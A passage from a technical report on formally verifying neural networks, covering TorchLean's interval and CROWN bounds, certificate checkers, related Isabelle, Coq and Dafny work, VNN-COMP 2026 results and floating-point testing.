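The fallback can loosen bounds at additions. If the two-neuron network ends in a linear layer with weights $(1,1)$, the α-CROWN rule gives $y\le3$. If it ends in an addition of two entries, which computes the same function, the rule falls back to the IBP interval and gives $y\le4$. Both bounds are true, but only the first proves that $y<3.5$. Residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, would lose cancellations at every such addition. A linear rule for addition would probably be easy to implement, since the code already has a function that adds two linear forms.

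Constant bounds come from IBP intervals, so for operations in the last row of the table, the CROWN theorem applies only if the user separately assumes or proves that those intervals are correct. According to the guide, some of the rules, especially for functions such as exponentials, are heuristics and may not enclose the true values. The May code has demonstrations with convolutional networks, attention and a small transformer. These use operations outside the proved list, so their bounds are useful for exploring a model but are not proven sound.

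### How TorchLean handles split neurons

In TorchLean's certificates, β labels each ReLU as off (−1), undecided (0) or on (1), a narrower use than the multipliers of β-CROWN. TorchLean's *α/β-CROWN certificate step function (graph dialect)* accepts "on" only if the neuron's interval has no negative values, and "off" only if it has no positive ones. If it accepts either label, it uses the exact rule for that neuron.

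This check works well when a solver splits the inputs. Suppose a network has one input $x$ in $[0,1]$ and a neuron $\operatorname{ReLU}(x-0.5)$. If the solver splits the interval at 0.5, the neuron is off for $x$ in $[0,0.5]$ and on for $x$ in $[0.5,1]$, and IBP confirms both labels.

This approach works less well when a solver splits neurons, as β-CROWN does. In the two-neuron network, $a$ is on in the triangular half of the square above a diagonal, but IBP can only describe boxes. On the full square, IBP gives $a$ the interval $[-2,2]$, so the check rejects the label "on". A certificate could supply the correct interval $[0,2]$ for the triangle, but IBP can't derive it, so the proof would need another justification.

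Cutting the square into smaller boxes avoids the problem but requires more cases. With 16 equal squares, CROWN proves that $y\le2.25$, which is enough for the claim about 2.5. The worst squares are the two corner ones with $x_1=1$, where one neuron is still undecided. Smaller squares bring the bound closer to 2 but never reach it, whereas splitting the two neurons gave exactly 2 with only four cases.

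TorchLean also leaves the solver's search outside the proofs. They require only that the slopes are between 0 and 1, that the labels fit the intervals, and that the cases together cover the whole region, regardless of why the solver chose particular slopes or splits.

### The paper and the current code

The May 2026 paper describes the IBP core as proved sound and the CROWN part as a mixture of proved rules and fallbacks. This matches the reference documentation, but the paper's general statements about "supported" operations suggest broader coverage than the list above. The paper describes a full Lean version of α,β-CROWN, including its search for slopes and splits, as ongoing work.

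By November, the TorchLean developers had moved IBP and CROWN to a new part of the code, `TorchLean.Verify`. According to the TorchLean README, verification now uses the same table of operators as training and differentiation, and users can request a check around an input directly after training by supplying a centre and a radius. A shared table makes it less likely that the verifier and the program implement an operation differently, but it doesn't prove that any bound rule is sound. The README doesn't name the soundness theorems for IBP or CROWN, so to make a claim about the current code, one would have to find the theorem for each operation and check its hypotheses rather than rely on the May list.

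### Proofs in Isabelle, Coq and Dafny

Other groups have verified neural networks in other proof systems, mostly with different methods. Brucker and Stell (2023), in *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL*, import networks trained in TensorFlow into the proof assistant Isabelle and prove properties of them over the real numbers. Their example is a small classifier for digits on a dot-matrix display. Each new network needs new proofs, whereas TorchLean's IBP theorem applies to every graph built from the supported operations. But a direct proof about one network doesn't have to rely on loose intervals.

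A ReLU network is piecewise affine, meaning that its inputs divide into regions and the network is a linear function plus a constant on each. In *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023) wrote a general procedure in Coq that converts a ReLU network into a list of these pieces, and proved that the list defines exactly the same function over the real numbers. For the two-neuron network, the pieces are the four cases in the table of splits. Coq's automatic procedure for linear inequalities can then prove that $y\le2$ in each.

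The drawback is that the number of pieces can double with every ReLU, so 20 ReLUs can produce about a million. The paper is a proof of concept and doesn't verify a large trained network. Branch and bound avoids much of this growth because CROWN's bounds can settle many pieces at once.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) came closest to a usable tool in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*. They wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks programs against their specifications, so the proof covers the certifier's own code. They used it on image classifiers for handwritten digits and clothing, with 784 inputs each, and for CIFAR-10 photographs, with 3,072 inputs.

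This certifier uses a Lipschitz constant instead of intervals or lines. It bounds how much the whole network can stretch a change in its input by multiplying together a bound for each layer. ReLU never stretches a change, so the only quantity needed for each layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

Earlier programs estimated this norm by power iteration, which applies the matrix repeatedly to a trial vector and measures the stretch. For the matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the norm is 2. Starting from $(1,1)$, power iteration gives 1.58 and then 1.84. It approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a number that is too small, and a certifier that uses it can approve inputs that aren't robust. Tobler and colleagues used a method that approaches from above, based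 on the inequality

$$\|W\|_2=\sqrt{\|W^{\top}W\|_2}\;\le\;\sqrt{\|W^{\top}W\|_F}\,,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the same matrix, that sum gives a first bound of 2.24, and the inequality improves it to 2.03. Repeating the step brings the bound closer to 2, and every bound along the way is safe to use.

In the two-neuron network, each of the two layers has norm $\sqrt2$, so the network can stretch a change by at most 2. The output at the centre of the square is 0 and the corners are at distance $\sqrt2$, which gives

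$$y\le2\sqrt2\approx2.83 .$$

This is slightly better than CROWN's 3, but not enough to prove the claim about 2.5. The example makes the method look better than it usually is, because 2 happens to be the network's exact Lipschitz constant. In deeper networks the product of the layers' norms is often far too large, so the method works best on networks trained to keep this product small.

All three projects prove their results for networks that run in real arithmetic, which is why Murray could find false certificates despite Tobler and colleagues' proof. Dafny also relies on a large automatic solver to check its proofs, whereas Lean, Isabelle and Coq each use a small kernel.

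## Experiments with certificate checking

The soundness proofs for CROWN hold for any valid slopes and splits, but most of a verifier's work is finding good ones. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines gradient ascent on a graphics card with branch and bound and extra constraints called cutting planes. It also uses integer programming for some smaller networks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Proving all this code correct would be a very large job, and any update could break the proof. It is much easier to leave the solver unverified, have it record why each answer is right, and verify only the small program that checks the record.

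FloatLib's division routine takes the same approach when it accepts a quotient from an unproved algorithm after checking it with one multiplication. For neural networks, the difficulty of the check depends on the solver's answer. If the solver finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on it. If the solver reports that no counterexample exists, checking that answer requires a certificate, which is a record that covers infinitely many inputs with a finite list of bounds.

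If the checker is sound, a faulty solver can waste time but can't establish anything false. Zombori and colleagues built a backdoored network that isn't robust, so a sound checker would reject any certificate of its robustness, whatever MIPVerify reported.

### A certificate for the two-neuron network

In the May 2026 TorchLean paper, a certificate is a JSON file that an outside solver writes and a Lean program reads. It identifies the graph and the input region. For each entry in the graph it gives an interval and, for CROWN, a lower and an upper linear function of the input. It can also include the slopes α and the on/off labels for ReLUs.

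Take the earlier network $y=\operatorname{ReLU}(a)+\operatorname{ReLU}(b)$ with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the claim that $y<3.5$. The part of the certificate that matters for this claim would be:

| Entry | Interval | Upper linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| $a=x_1+x_2$ | [−2, 2] | $x_1+x_2$ |
| $b=x_1-x_2$ | [−2, 2] | $x_1-x_2$ |
| $\operatorname{ReLU}(a)$ | [0, 2] | $(x_1+x_2)/2+1$ |
| $\operatorname{ReLU}(b)$ | [0, 2] | $(x_1-x_2)/2+1$ |
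| $y$ | [0, 4] | $x_1+2$ |

The checker rounds all the numbers to a fixed grid and goes through the entries in order. It confirms that each entry exists in the graph, has the right shape and uses only entries already checked. It then recomputes that entry's bound from the earlier bounds with its own rule and compares the result with the certificate. For $\operatorname{ReLU}(a)$, it takes the interval $[-2,2]$, finds the line through $(-2,0)$ and $(2,2)$, and substitutes $x_1+x_2$ for $a$.

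The last step checks the property itself. On the square, $x_1+2$ is at most 3, which is less than 3.5, so the property holds. For a classifier, this step would be the margin comparison between scores.

Now suppose the certificate gives $y\le x_1+1$ instead. This bound is true, but the checker rejects it because its rule yields only $x_1+2$. To see that the bound is true, note that $y$ equals $x_1+1$ at each corner of the square, and a convex function that equals a linear function at the corners can't rise above it between them. The checker therefore accepts tighter bounds from a solver with a better method only if the certificate also contains a justification that the checker can verify. Since Lean recomputes every bound, the useful contents of such a certificate are the slopes, labels and splits, which took a search to find.

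George and colleagues describe the comparison in two ways that don't quite agree. In one passage, a bound may be looser than the recomputed one, so $y\le x_1+2.2$ would pass. In another, the two bounds have to match after rounding to the grid. Requiring a match is inconvenient for a solver that rounds outward, since its bounds will be slightly looser, but it is closer to the IBP theorem in the May code, which assumes that each stored interval is exactly the one the rule computes. Extending that theorem to looser intervals should be easy, because any interval that contains the rule's result also contains the true value.

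Two bounds that differ by less than a grid step can round to the same number, so a certificate might pass with a bound slightly tighter than the rule allows. Rounding outward would prevent this, as would continuing with the recomputed bounds instead of the solver's.

### Covering a split region

When a solver splits the input region, the certificate contains a separate set of bounds for each piece, or leaf. The checker has to confirm the bounds and the property on every leaf, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of leaves. It also has to confirm that the leaves cover the whole region.

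Coverage is easy to get wrong. If one leaf covers $x_1$ from −1 to 0 and the next covers 0.1 to 1, both can pass, but the certificate proves nothing about an input with $x_1=0.05$. Rounding can create a smaller gap, for example if the solver ends one leaf at 0.3333 and starts the next at 0.3334.

With one input, a program can sort the leaves and check that their ends meet. Deciding whether an arbitrary list of boxes covers a region can be very slow when there are hundreds of inputs, and adding up volumes doesn't help because an overlap in one place can offset a gap in another. Storing the solver's tree of cuts in the certificate is simpler. Each cut divides a box into two that share a face, so the leaves cover the region.

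George and colleagues list coverage among the things their checker validates. But their paper's sample code for the controller experiment tests only that every box in a list satisfies an inequality, so an empty list would pass. Because they present the code as schematic, the omission isn't evidence of a bug in TorchLean, but it does show that a programmer could easily leave out the coverage check.

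### Accepted, sound and proved

As George and colleagues note in the November 2026 README, a checker's acceptance leads to a theorem about the network only with a soundness theorem and kernel-checked evidence of the acceptance. In outline, the Lean code looks like this:

```lean
#eval check g c                          -- runs the checker, prints true

theorem sound : check g c = true → Robust g := ...

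theorem accepted : check g c = true := by decide

theorem robust : Robust g := sound accepted
```

The first line runs the checker as a program. If the checker is good, its output is good evidence of robustness, but Lean doesn't record that output as a fact that later proofs can use. The theorem `sound` states that if the checker accepts a certificate, the network is robust, and its proof doesn't require running the checker. The theorem `accepted` states that the checker returns true on this certificate, and `decide` proves it by having the kernel carry out the calculation. Proving in Lean that the network is robust requires both theorems.

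The kernel is much slower than compiled code, so checking `accepted` can be slow for a large network. `native_decide` instead relies on the compiled checker's result. This is a reasonable compromise for many purposes, although a compiler bug could then lead to a false theorem.

None of this establishes that the solver is correct in general, since it could produce a valid certificate for this network and still be wrong about many others.

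### Thirty MNIST properties

The main comparison in the TorchLean paper uses 30 robustness properties of fully connected networks for MNIST digits, in the format of the VNN-COMP verification competition. A Python script converts each network and property into a file that Lean can read. The Lean program then answers "safe" if its bounds rule out a violation and "unknown" otherwise. George and colleagues report these results:

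| Program | Method | Safe (of 30) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | IBP | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | CROWN, bounding the property directly | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | The same with imported slopes | 6 | 14.21 s |
| Outside solver, processor | α-CROWN | 13 | 8.39 s |
| Outside solver, graphics card | α-CROWN | 13 | 7.67 s |

IBP's soundness theorem for whole graphs is the strongest in the May code, but IBP settled none of the properties on networks with hidden layers. CROWN settled a fifth of them.

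The slopes in the third row, which came from an outside optimiser, cut Lean's time by more than a third but settled no further properties, although α-CROWN proved 13. George and colleagues conclude that closing the gap would usually take better bounds on the hidden neurons, or splitting. α-CROWN doesn't split, so better bounds on the hidden neurons are the likelier explanation for the seven extra properties. A checker that accepts only the bounds its own rules produce can't use α-CROWN's bounds. To replay these results, it would need the slopes for each hidden neuron's own backward calculation and would have to repeat those calculations.

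The 13 results therefore come from an untrusted solver, and the paper states that they become TorchLean claims only after Lean replays their certificates. Some of the other 17 properties may be false, because neither program in the comparison looked for counterexamples.

The paper calls the Lean rows "Lean-verified", which here means only that a compiled Lean program accepted the bounds. For speed, George and colleagues ran the program with Lean's built-in 64-bit numbers, which were opaque to the kernel in May. The kernel therefore couldn't repeat the calculation, and the run produced no theorem about any of the six properties.

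Lean's newer models of floating-point numbers remove that obstacle, but others would remain. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic doesn't round bounds outward, so a computed bound can be slightly too tight, and the soundness theorems don't account for this. The six results also came from the backward version of CROWN, which none of the main theorems in the May code covers. Even a theorem about the network over real numbers would not establish how the network behaves in 32-bit arithmetic.

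The six answers are probably right, because errors in 64-bit arithmetic are tiny compared with typical margins, and Murray's search around ordinary images found no failures at normal distances. A proof would matter more if the network came from someone with a reason to cheat.

### The digits classifier

The digits experiment is easier because the classifier has a single linear layer, so there are no ReLUs to approximate and no reason to split. An outside program exported bounds on the ten scores for each test image, and a Lean checker replayed them and compared the scores. It accepted 318 of 360 images at radius 0.02. The 360 checks took an average of 0.032 milliseconds each, and the longest took 0.057 milliseconds.

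The network classified 349 images correctly, but 31 of those answers have no certificate. Some of the 31 may still be robust, because the test George and colleagues describe bounds each score separately. A certificate that bounded the nine differences between scores could have shown whether each of the 31 answers was robust.

With only 640 weights, this would also be a good candidate for a complete proof. The certificate could use exact fractions, and the kernel could probably repeat the whole calculation in reasonable time.

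### A controller and its Lyapunov function

A neural controller reads the state $x$ of a physical system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and chooses an action $u(x)$. To prove that the system settles down, engineers look for a Lyapunov function $V$, which behaves like energy. It is zero at the resting state, positive elsewhere, and falls as the system moves. If the system follows $\dot x=f(x,u(x))$, the rate of change is

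$$\dot V(x)=\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u(x)) .$$

A certificate divides the state space into boxes and bounds $V$ and $\dot V$ on each. For example, the system $\dot x=-x$ with $V=x^2$ has $\dot V=-2x^2$. For $x$ between 0.5 and 1, $\dot V$ lies between −2 and −0.5, so $V$ falls at a rate of at least 0.5 throughout the box. For $x$ between 0 and 0.1, the upper bound on $\dot V$ is 0, which doesn't prove that $V$ strictly decreases. States near the equilibrium therefore need a separate argument.

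George and colleagues followed a two-stage method for training the controller and $V$ together. The first stage estimates the region from which the system settles. The second searches that region for states that break the conditions and retrains the networks to remove them. They started both versions of the second stage from the same first-stage weights, with networks of width 100, ten candidate states and a single search step:

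| Second stage | Time | Candidates with positive loss |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 32-bit | about 0.015 s | 9 of 10 |
| TorchLean, bit-level binary32 | about 1,212 s | 7 of 10 |

TorchLean took roughly 80,000 times as long. Most of the extra time presumably comes from doing the arithmetic in software. The counts differ, so the two runs didn't behave identically, and the paper doesn't explain why. The ratio therefore compares two whole programs and is a rough guide to how much the bit-level model slows execution.

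TorchLean also computed a CROWN upper bound of about 0.1869 for the loss on a small box of inputs. In a search for counterexamples, a positive loss normally marks a violated condition. If that applies here, a stability proof would need a bound of zero or less, so this bound is too weak to rule out violations in the box. The experiment shows that the same Lean code can train a controller and compute bounds on it, but the figures don't include a certified region for the controller.

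### A network that solves a differential equation

A physics-informed neural network approximates the solution of a differential equation. The TorchLean example is Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, in which a function $u$ of time and position should satisfy

$$u_t+u\,u_x-\nu\,u_{xx}=0 .$$

The subscripts denote derivatives and $\nu$ is the viscosity. A trained network won't satisfy the equation exactly. The left-hand side, called the residual, measures how far off it is. A certificate should prove that the residual is at most some $\varepsilon$ in size everywhere in a region.

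This requires bounds on the derivatives as well as on $u$. For a single neuron $u=\tanh(x)$, write $t=\tanh(x)$. Then

$$u_x=1-t^2,\qquad u_{xx}=-2t\,(1-t^2).$$

For $x$ between 0 and 0.1, $t$ lies between 0 and 0.0997. Interval arithmetic puts $u_x$ between 0.990 and 1, and $u_{xx}$ between −0.1994 and 0. This neuron doesn't depend on time, so $u_t=0$. With $\nu=0.1$, the residual satisfies

$$0\;\le\;u\,u_x-0.1\,u_{xx}\;\le\;0.0997+0.0199\;\approx\;0.120 .$$

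The true maximum is about 0.118, so the bound is quite tight on such a small interval. In a full network, TorchLean passes bounds for the first and second derivatives forward through the graph along with the bounds for the values. The May version supports this for linear layers and some smooth functions such as $\tanh$. The IBP theorem covers only a network's values, so these extra passes need their own soundness proofs.

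George and colleagues describe the method without giving a residual bound, a tolerance or a running time for a trained network, so readers can't judge how well it works on a realistic example. They describe its coverage both as a bound at "verification points" and as a bound over the whole domain, but the second requires boxes that leave no gaps between the points. Showing that a small residual implies a small error in the solution would also require an argument about how errors in the equation and the boundary conditions grow over time.

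### What leading verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, shows roughly what a certificate checker would have to keep up with. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, none for a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer. A guess therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it has a more than 93.75% chance of being correct.

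α,β-CROWN won in both of the latest years. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third among seven tools. In 2026 there were thirteen tools, and the regular track had 3,373 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of its results were:

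| Benchmark | Network parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every problem for the largest network but only 38 of 60 in a benchmark of much smaller image classifiers. Konstantin Kaulen had trained these classifiers for robustness and selected them partly because their properties were hard to settle. α,β-CROWN had left about 5% of 60,000 such properties undecided when given up to 1,000 seconds per image.

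The most useful comparison for TorchLean is SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It produced 544 proofs, about 27% of the winner's total. A checker limited to such bounds would probably miss most of what a leading verifier can prove, so support for splitting matters much more than another small improvement in the slopes.

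### Wrong answers in the competition

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer in the regular track that the organisers counted as wrong:

| Tool | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These totals don't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples. A last-minute bug made Agate write out invalid counterexamples, which probably explains most of its total. NeuralSAT made 86 of its errors on one benchmark of sentence classifiers. It solved 963 of that benchmark's 1,080 problems correctly, but the penalties brought its points down to −3,270, so its score for the benchmark was zero.

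A counterexample near the boundary can be valid in one program and invalid in another. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the constraints, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to meet the input constraints exactly, and ran the network on it in a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software. If the output missed its constraints by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool still got full points, but its counterexample couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible, but that they still depend on the software.

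False proofs are harder to catch, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They count a proof as correct unless someone produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that no violation exists if it hasn't found one. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound, but the tool received credit for 204 of them, with only two penalties in the whole track. The results may well be right, but the scoring can't distinguish them from proofs.

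Some benchmarks address this by using problems with known answers. One encodes logic puzzles whose solutions the designers already have. Another, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN made its one error on this benchmark. Such tests can expose a faulty verifier, but a verifier that passes them may still be wrong about a different network.

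Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, illustrates another reason to use certificates. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and it solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error. AI-written verifiers can evidently be very good, but if an AI can produce one in two months, reviewing each by hand becomes impractical. A sound checker could validate certificates from any of them. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs for "no violation" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

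### Proofs from Marabou and from branch and bound

Some verifiers can already produce such proofs. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz added this ability to Marabou, a verifier that combines linear inequalities with an on-or-off choice for each ReLU. Their proofs use Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by suitable non-negative numbers and adding the results gives an obvious contradiction.

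The two-neuron network gives a small example. To prove that $y<2.5$, suppose instead that $y\ge2.5$, and consider the case where both neurons are on. Then $y=2x_1$, and the input region gives $x_1\le1$. Multiplying the last inequality by 2 leads to

$$2.5\;\le\;y\;=\;2x_1\;\le\;2 ,$$

which is impossible. The solver had to find the multiplier 2, while the checker only has to multiply and add. In a real network there may be thousands of multipliers, and rounding can leave terms that don't quite cancel. The checker can bound those leftovers using the known range of each variable, so an inaccurate multiplier may cause a rejection but not a false proof.

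A full proof is a tree of cases with one such contradiction at each leaf. The proof for $y<2.5$ needs three leaves, because only the case where $a$ is on has to be split again. Checking a leaf takes little more than one pass through its inequalities, but the proof for a large network can have a huge number of leaves. When Isac and colleagues tested their method on the ACAS Xu networks, producing proofs added little to the solver's running time.

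Marabou's original checker was an unverified C++ program. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin and colleagues (2025) describe one they wrote in Imandra, which, like Lean, is both a programming language and a theorem prover. The checker uses exact arithmetic instead of floating-point, and they proved that whenever it accepts a proof, the inequalities have no solution. The TorchLean MNIST run lacked this combination. However, exact arithmetic is slower than floating-point arithmetic, and it slows further as the fractions get longer. The guarantee is also limited to the network over real numbers, as in TorchLean's soundness theorems.

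To make proofs less dependent on one solver, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer's *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2026) uses a tree of on/off neuron choices as a common format for branch-and-bound verifiers. The solver records which neurons it split, and the checker proves for itself that each leaf contains no violation. This keeps certificates small and lets different verifiers share a checker, but the checker must do more work at each leaf than if the certificate supplied the multipliers.

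The May version of TorchLean's checker couldn't replay most trees of this kind, because it rejects on/off labels that the neurons' intervals don't already imply. One solution would be to add Farkas multipliers to the certificate. Lean could then check each leaf with exact fractions, and the soundness proof would need little more than the fact that adding true inequalities gives a true inequality.

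## Tests of the links that proofs do not cover

An accepted certificate and a soundness theorem together give a theorem about a computation graph inside Lean. To apply it to a running classifier, one also has to connect the graph to the program that someone wrote and to the chip that runs it. In TorchLean, these links have very different support:

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| TorchLean program to graph | Proved for a class of forward programs |
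| PyTorch, JAX or ONNX model to graph | Structure and types checked; meaning tested on samples or assumed |
| FloatLib's fast software routines to its reference definitions | Proved |
| FloatLib's reference definitions to IEEE 754 | Tested, and partly proved through the theory of rounding |
| Lean's binary32 to the processor | Tested or assumed |
| Graph operation to GPU routine | Tested or assumed |

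### From a TorchLean program to its graph

Programmers call the conversion of a program into a graph "lowering". In the May 2026 TorchLean paper, George and colleagues prove for a class of forward programs that

$$\operatorname{Eval}_{\text{graph}}\big(\operatorname{lower}(p,\theta),\,x\big)=\operatorname{Eval}_{\text{program}}(p,\theta,x)$$

for every program $p$ in the class, all weights $\theta$ and every input $x$. Each side returns either a value or a named error, such as a shape mismatch, so lowering can't turn a program that fails into one that appears to work.

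The proof goes through the program piece by piece. For a linear layer, lowering adds four entries to the graph: the weights, the offsets, the product of the weights with the input, and the final sum. The proof must show that each new entry uses only earlier ones, has the right shape, and computes the same value as the corresponding part of the program. If this holds for every kind of layer, the theorem follows by induction.

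This works because the programs in the class are data, and Lean can go through the few forms they can take. An ordinary TorchLean model is a Lean function that takes the basic operations as arguments, so the same definition can either run immediately or build a graph. A theorem about all such functions would have to establish that each one treats the two sets of operations alike, and the proof could not go through a list of cases. George and colleagues suggest either a general theory of such functions (known as parametricity) or a different encoding of programs, and leave both to future work. It should still be possible to prove the equation directly for one particular model.

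The earlier theorem about immediate, or "eager", runs is weaker because the matching graph can depend on the run. For example, a program might return $x$ if $x$ is positive and $2x$ otherwise. A run at $x=1$ produces a graph that returns $x$ for every input. The theorem guarantees the output and gradient of that run, which are both 1. But at $x=-1$ the graph returns $-1$ and the program returns $-2$, so bounds computed from this graph for the interval $[-1,1]$ would be bounds on a different function. A robustness claim needs the lowering theorem, in which one graph has to work for every input.

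The stored graph must also be converted into a form that can run. According to the TorchLean guide, a further theorem shows that a successful conversion preserves the graph's meaning for supported operations.

### Models from PyTorch, JAX and ONNX

TorchLean has no definition in Lean of what a Python program means, so there is no equation to prove for a model written in Python. It can, however, check a graph captured from the model. In the November 2026 code, a user adds `torchlean.compile` to a PyTorch or JAX model. According to the TorchLean README, the first call captures the computation for the whole batch and checks the graph's structure and types. An unsupported capture or a failed check raises an error. PyTorch or JAX then runs the captured computation with its own automatic differentiation, so the predictions come from the same software as before.

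A structural check would catch an entry that refers to a later one, or a weight matrix of the wrong shape, but not a sigmoid recorded as a tanh. The TorchLean guide for the May code ranks connections to outside tools by how much Lean has done: launched the tool, parsed its output, checked the shapes, replayed the calculation, or proved a theorem. An imported graph normally reaches the third level, where Lean has checked the shapes.

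ONNX, the exchange format of the verification competition, numbers the versions of its operator set, and an operator's meaning can change between versions. Softmax changed in version 13. For a tensor of shape [2, 3, 4], earlier versions by default normalize all 12 values belonging to each first index together, while later ones normalize along the last dimension, four values at a time. A converter that ignores the version number can therefore import a different function whose output still has the right shape. The two definitions agree on an ordinary table of scores with one row per image, so the mistake might go unnoticed.

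Running the original model and the imported graph on the same few inputs is a good way to catch this kind of error, because a softmax over the wrong values will change nearly every output. Such a small test is much less likely to reveal a missing branch that only rare inputs take.

### The contract for processor arithmetic

Suppose someone has proved a bound in TorchLean's bit-level model and wants to run the network with the processor's own instructions. In the May paper, George and colleagues write the missing link as a contract. For addition, it is

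$$\operatorname{bits}(x+_{\text{cpu}}y)=\operatorname{bits}(x)\oplus\operatorname{bits}(y)\qquad\text{if } x,\;y\text{ and the sum are finite},$$

where $\oplus$ is addition in the bit-level model. Their schematic listing has a similar condition for multiplication and one for ReLU. A theorem about the deployed program takes the contract as a hypothesis, so anyone who reads the theorem can see it. Lean can't prove the hypothesis, because it is about a physical machine.

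Processors that replace subnormal results with zero break the equation directly, because the numbers involved are all finite.

Errors are harder to notice when a compiler fuses or reorders operations, because each instruction can satisfy its contract while the whole program computes something else. The contract must therefore specify compiler settings and the order of operations as well as the arithmetic of single instructions.

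NaNs cause a smaller problem. IEEE 754 doesn't fully specify which NaN bit pattern an operation should return. The bit-level model uses one fixed rule, so a processor with a different rule can return different bits, though this rarely matters in practice. The conditions for addition and multiplication avoid the issue by requiring finite numbers, but the listing's condition for ReLU also covers NaN inputs. A program that returns $x$ if $x>0$ and 0 otherwise turns NaN into 0, because $x>0$ is false when $x$ is NaN. PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN instead, so at most one of the two can match the model.

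### FloatLib's tests

The Lean side of such a contract can also be wrong. If FloatLib's definition of addition did not match the standard, a fast routine could still be proved to match that definition. George and colleagues therefore compared their definitions with independent implementations. They ran 102,454,320 cases from the TestFloat suite and found no differences in the results or in the five status flags, counting two NaNs as equal if they were of the same kind. About 96% of the cases were fused multiply-adds, and the remaining 4.3 million tested other operations. Smaller comparisons with IBM's test vectors (81,513 cases) and the solver Z3 (27,492 cases) also found no differences.

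These tests ran the reference definitions. The results also apply to FloatLib's certified fast routines, which are proved equal to those definitions, but not to the processor's floating-point instructions, which the suite did not run here.

Addition alone has $2^{64}$ possible input pairs in binary32, about $1.8\times10^{19}$, so even 102 million cases are a tiny sample. Failures can also be rare. George and colleagues found two errors in SoftPosit in one batch of 9,175,040 comparisons. At that rate, a random sample of a million cases would include no errors about four times in five.

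One failure was a false tie of the kind described earlier, in a 14-bit fused multiply-add. The exact result, $64{,}768+2^{-48}$, is just above the midpoint between the neighbouring posits 64,512 and 65,024, but SoftPosit rounded it down. In an earlier batch, George and colleagues found a different mistake in the generic routines for 32-bit posits, which shift a number by $28-29=-1$ places. C does not define the result of a shift by a negative number. SoftPosit's dedicated 32-bit routines return the right answers for the same inputs.

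A proof would have ruled out the 14-bit failure, because FloatLib's theorem about discarding low bits covers every input, however rare. But a proof about a model can't show that the model departs from the standard, or that a particular chip departs from the model. A test can find such differences because it runs the chip itself, with the compiler and settings that someone actually uses.

Small formats can be tested exhaustively. George and colleagues compared FloatLib with FLoPS on every pair of inputs for addition, multiplication and division in one 4-bit and two 8-bit formats. All 529,152 results, including those from a selection of fused multiply-adds, were identical. A comparison of format conversions in FloatLib and TensorLib, another Lean library, found 2,964 cases where the two returned NaNs with opposite signs. The difference would not affect a numerical theorem, since both results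 are NaN, but it would affect a program that compares stored bits.

### The speed of proved arithmetic

If proved software arithmetic were fast enough, nobody would need the contract for the processor. George and colleagues timed FloatLib against several libraries that do the same work:

| Operation | FloatLib | Other library |
|---|---|---|
| Binary32 addition | 138.6 ns | 34.1 ns (MPFR), 22.9 ns (SoftFloat) |
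| 32-bit posit multiplication | 288.9 ns | 266.5 ns (Universal) |
| 4,096-bit posit multiplication | 7.25 µs | 839.63 µs (Universal) |
| 8-bit P3109 division | 4.91 µs | 7.00 µs (FLoPS) |
| 4-bit P3109 fused multiply-add | 5.86 µs | 5.16 µs (FLoPS) |

FloatLib was slower than MPFR, a mature C library for arithmetic at any precision, in all 84 comparisons. It was faster than Universal, a C++ library, in 34 of 65 comparisons, mostly at large widths, and faster than FLoPS in nine of twelve. The times include choosing the inputs and reading the results, and each operation was timed on 16 fixed sets of inputs, so the results are a rough guide to other workloads.

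At 138.6 nanoseconds each, the 640 additions in the digits classifier would take about 0.09 milliseconds, which is fast enough. A billion additions would take more than two minutes, so large networks still need hardware arithmetic, usually on a graphics card.

### Sums on a graphics card

A graphics card adds a long list of numbers by splitting it among many threads. In one common method, each thread adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of these additions depends on timing, so with partial sums such as $2^{24}$, 1 and 1, the same program can return different answers on the same card.

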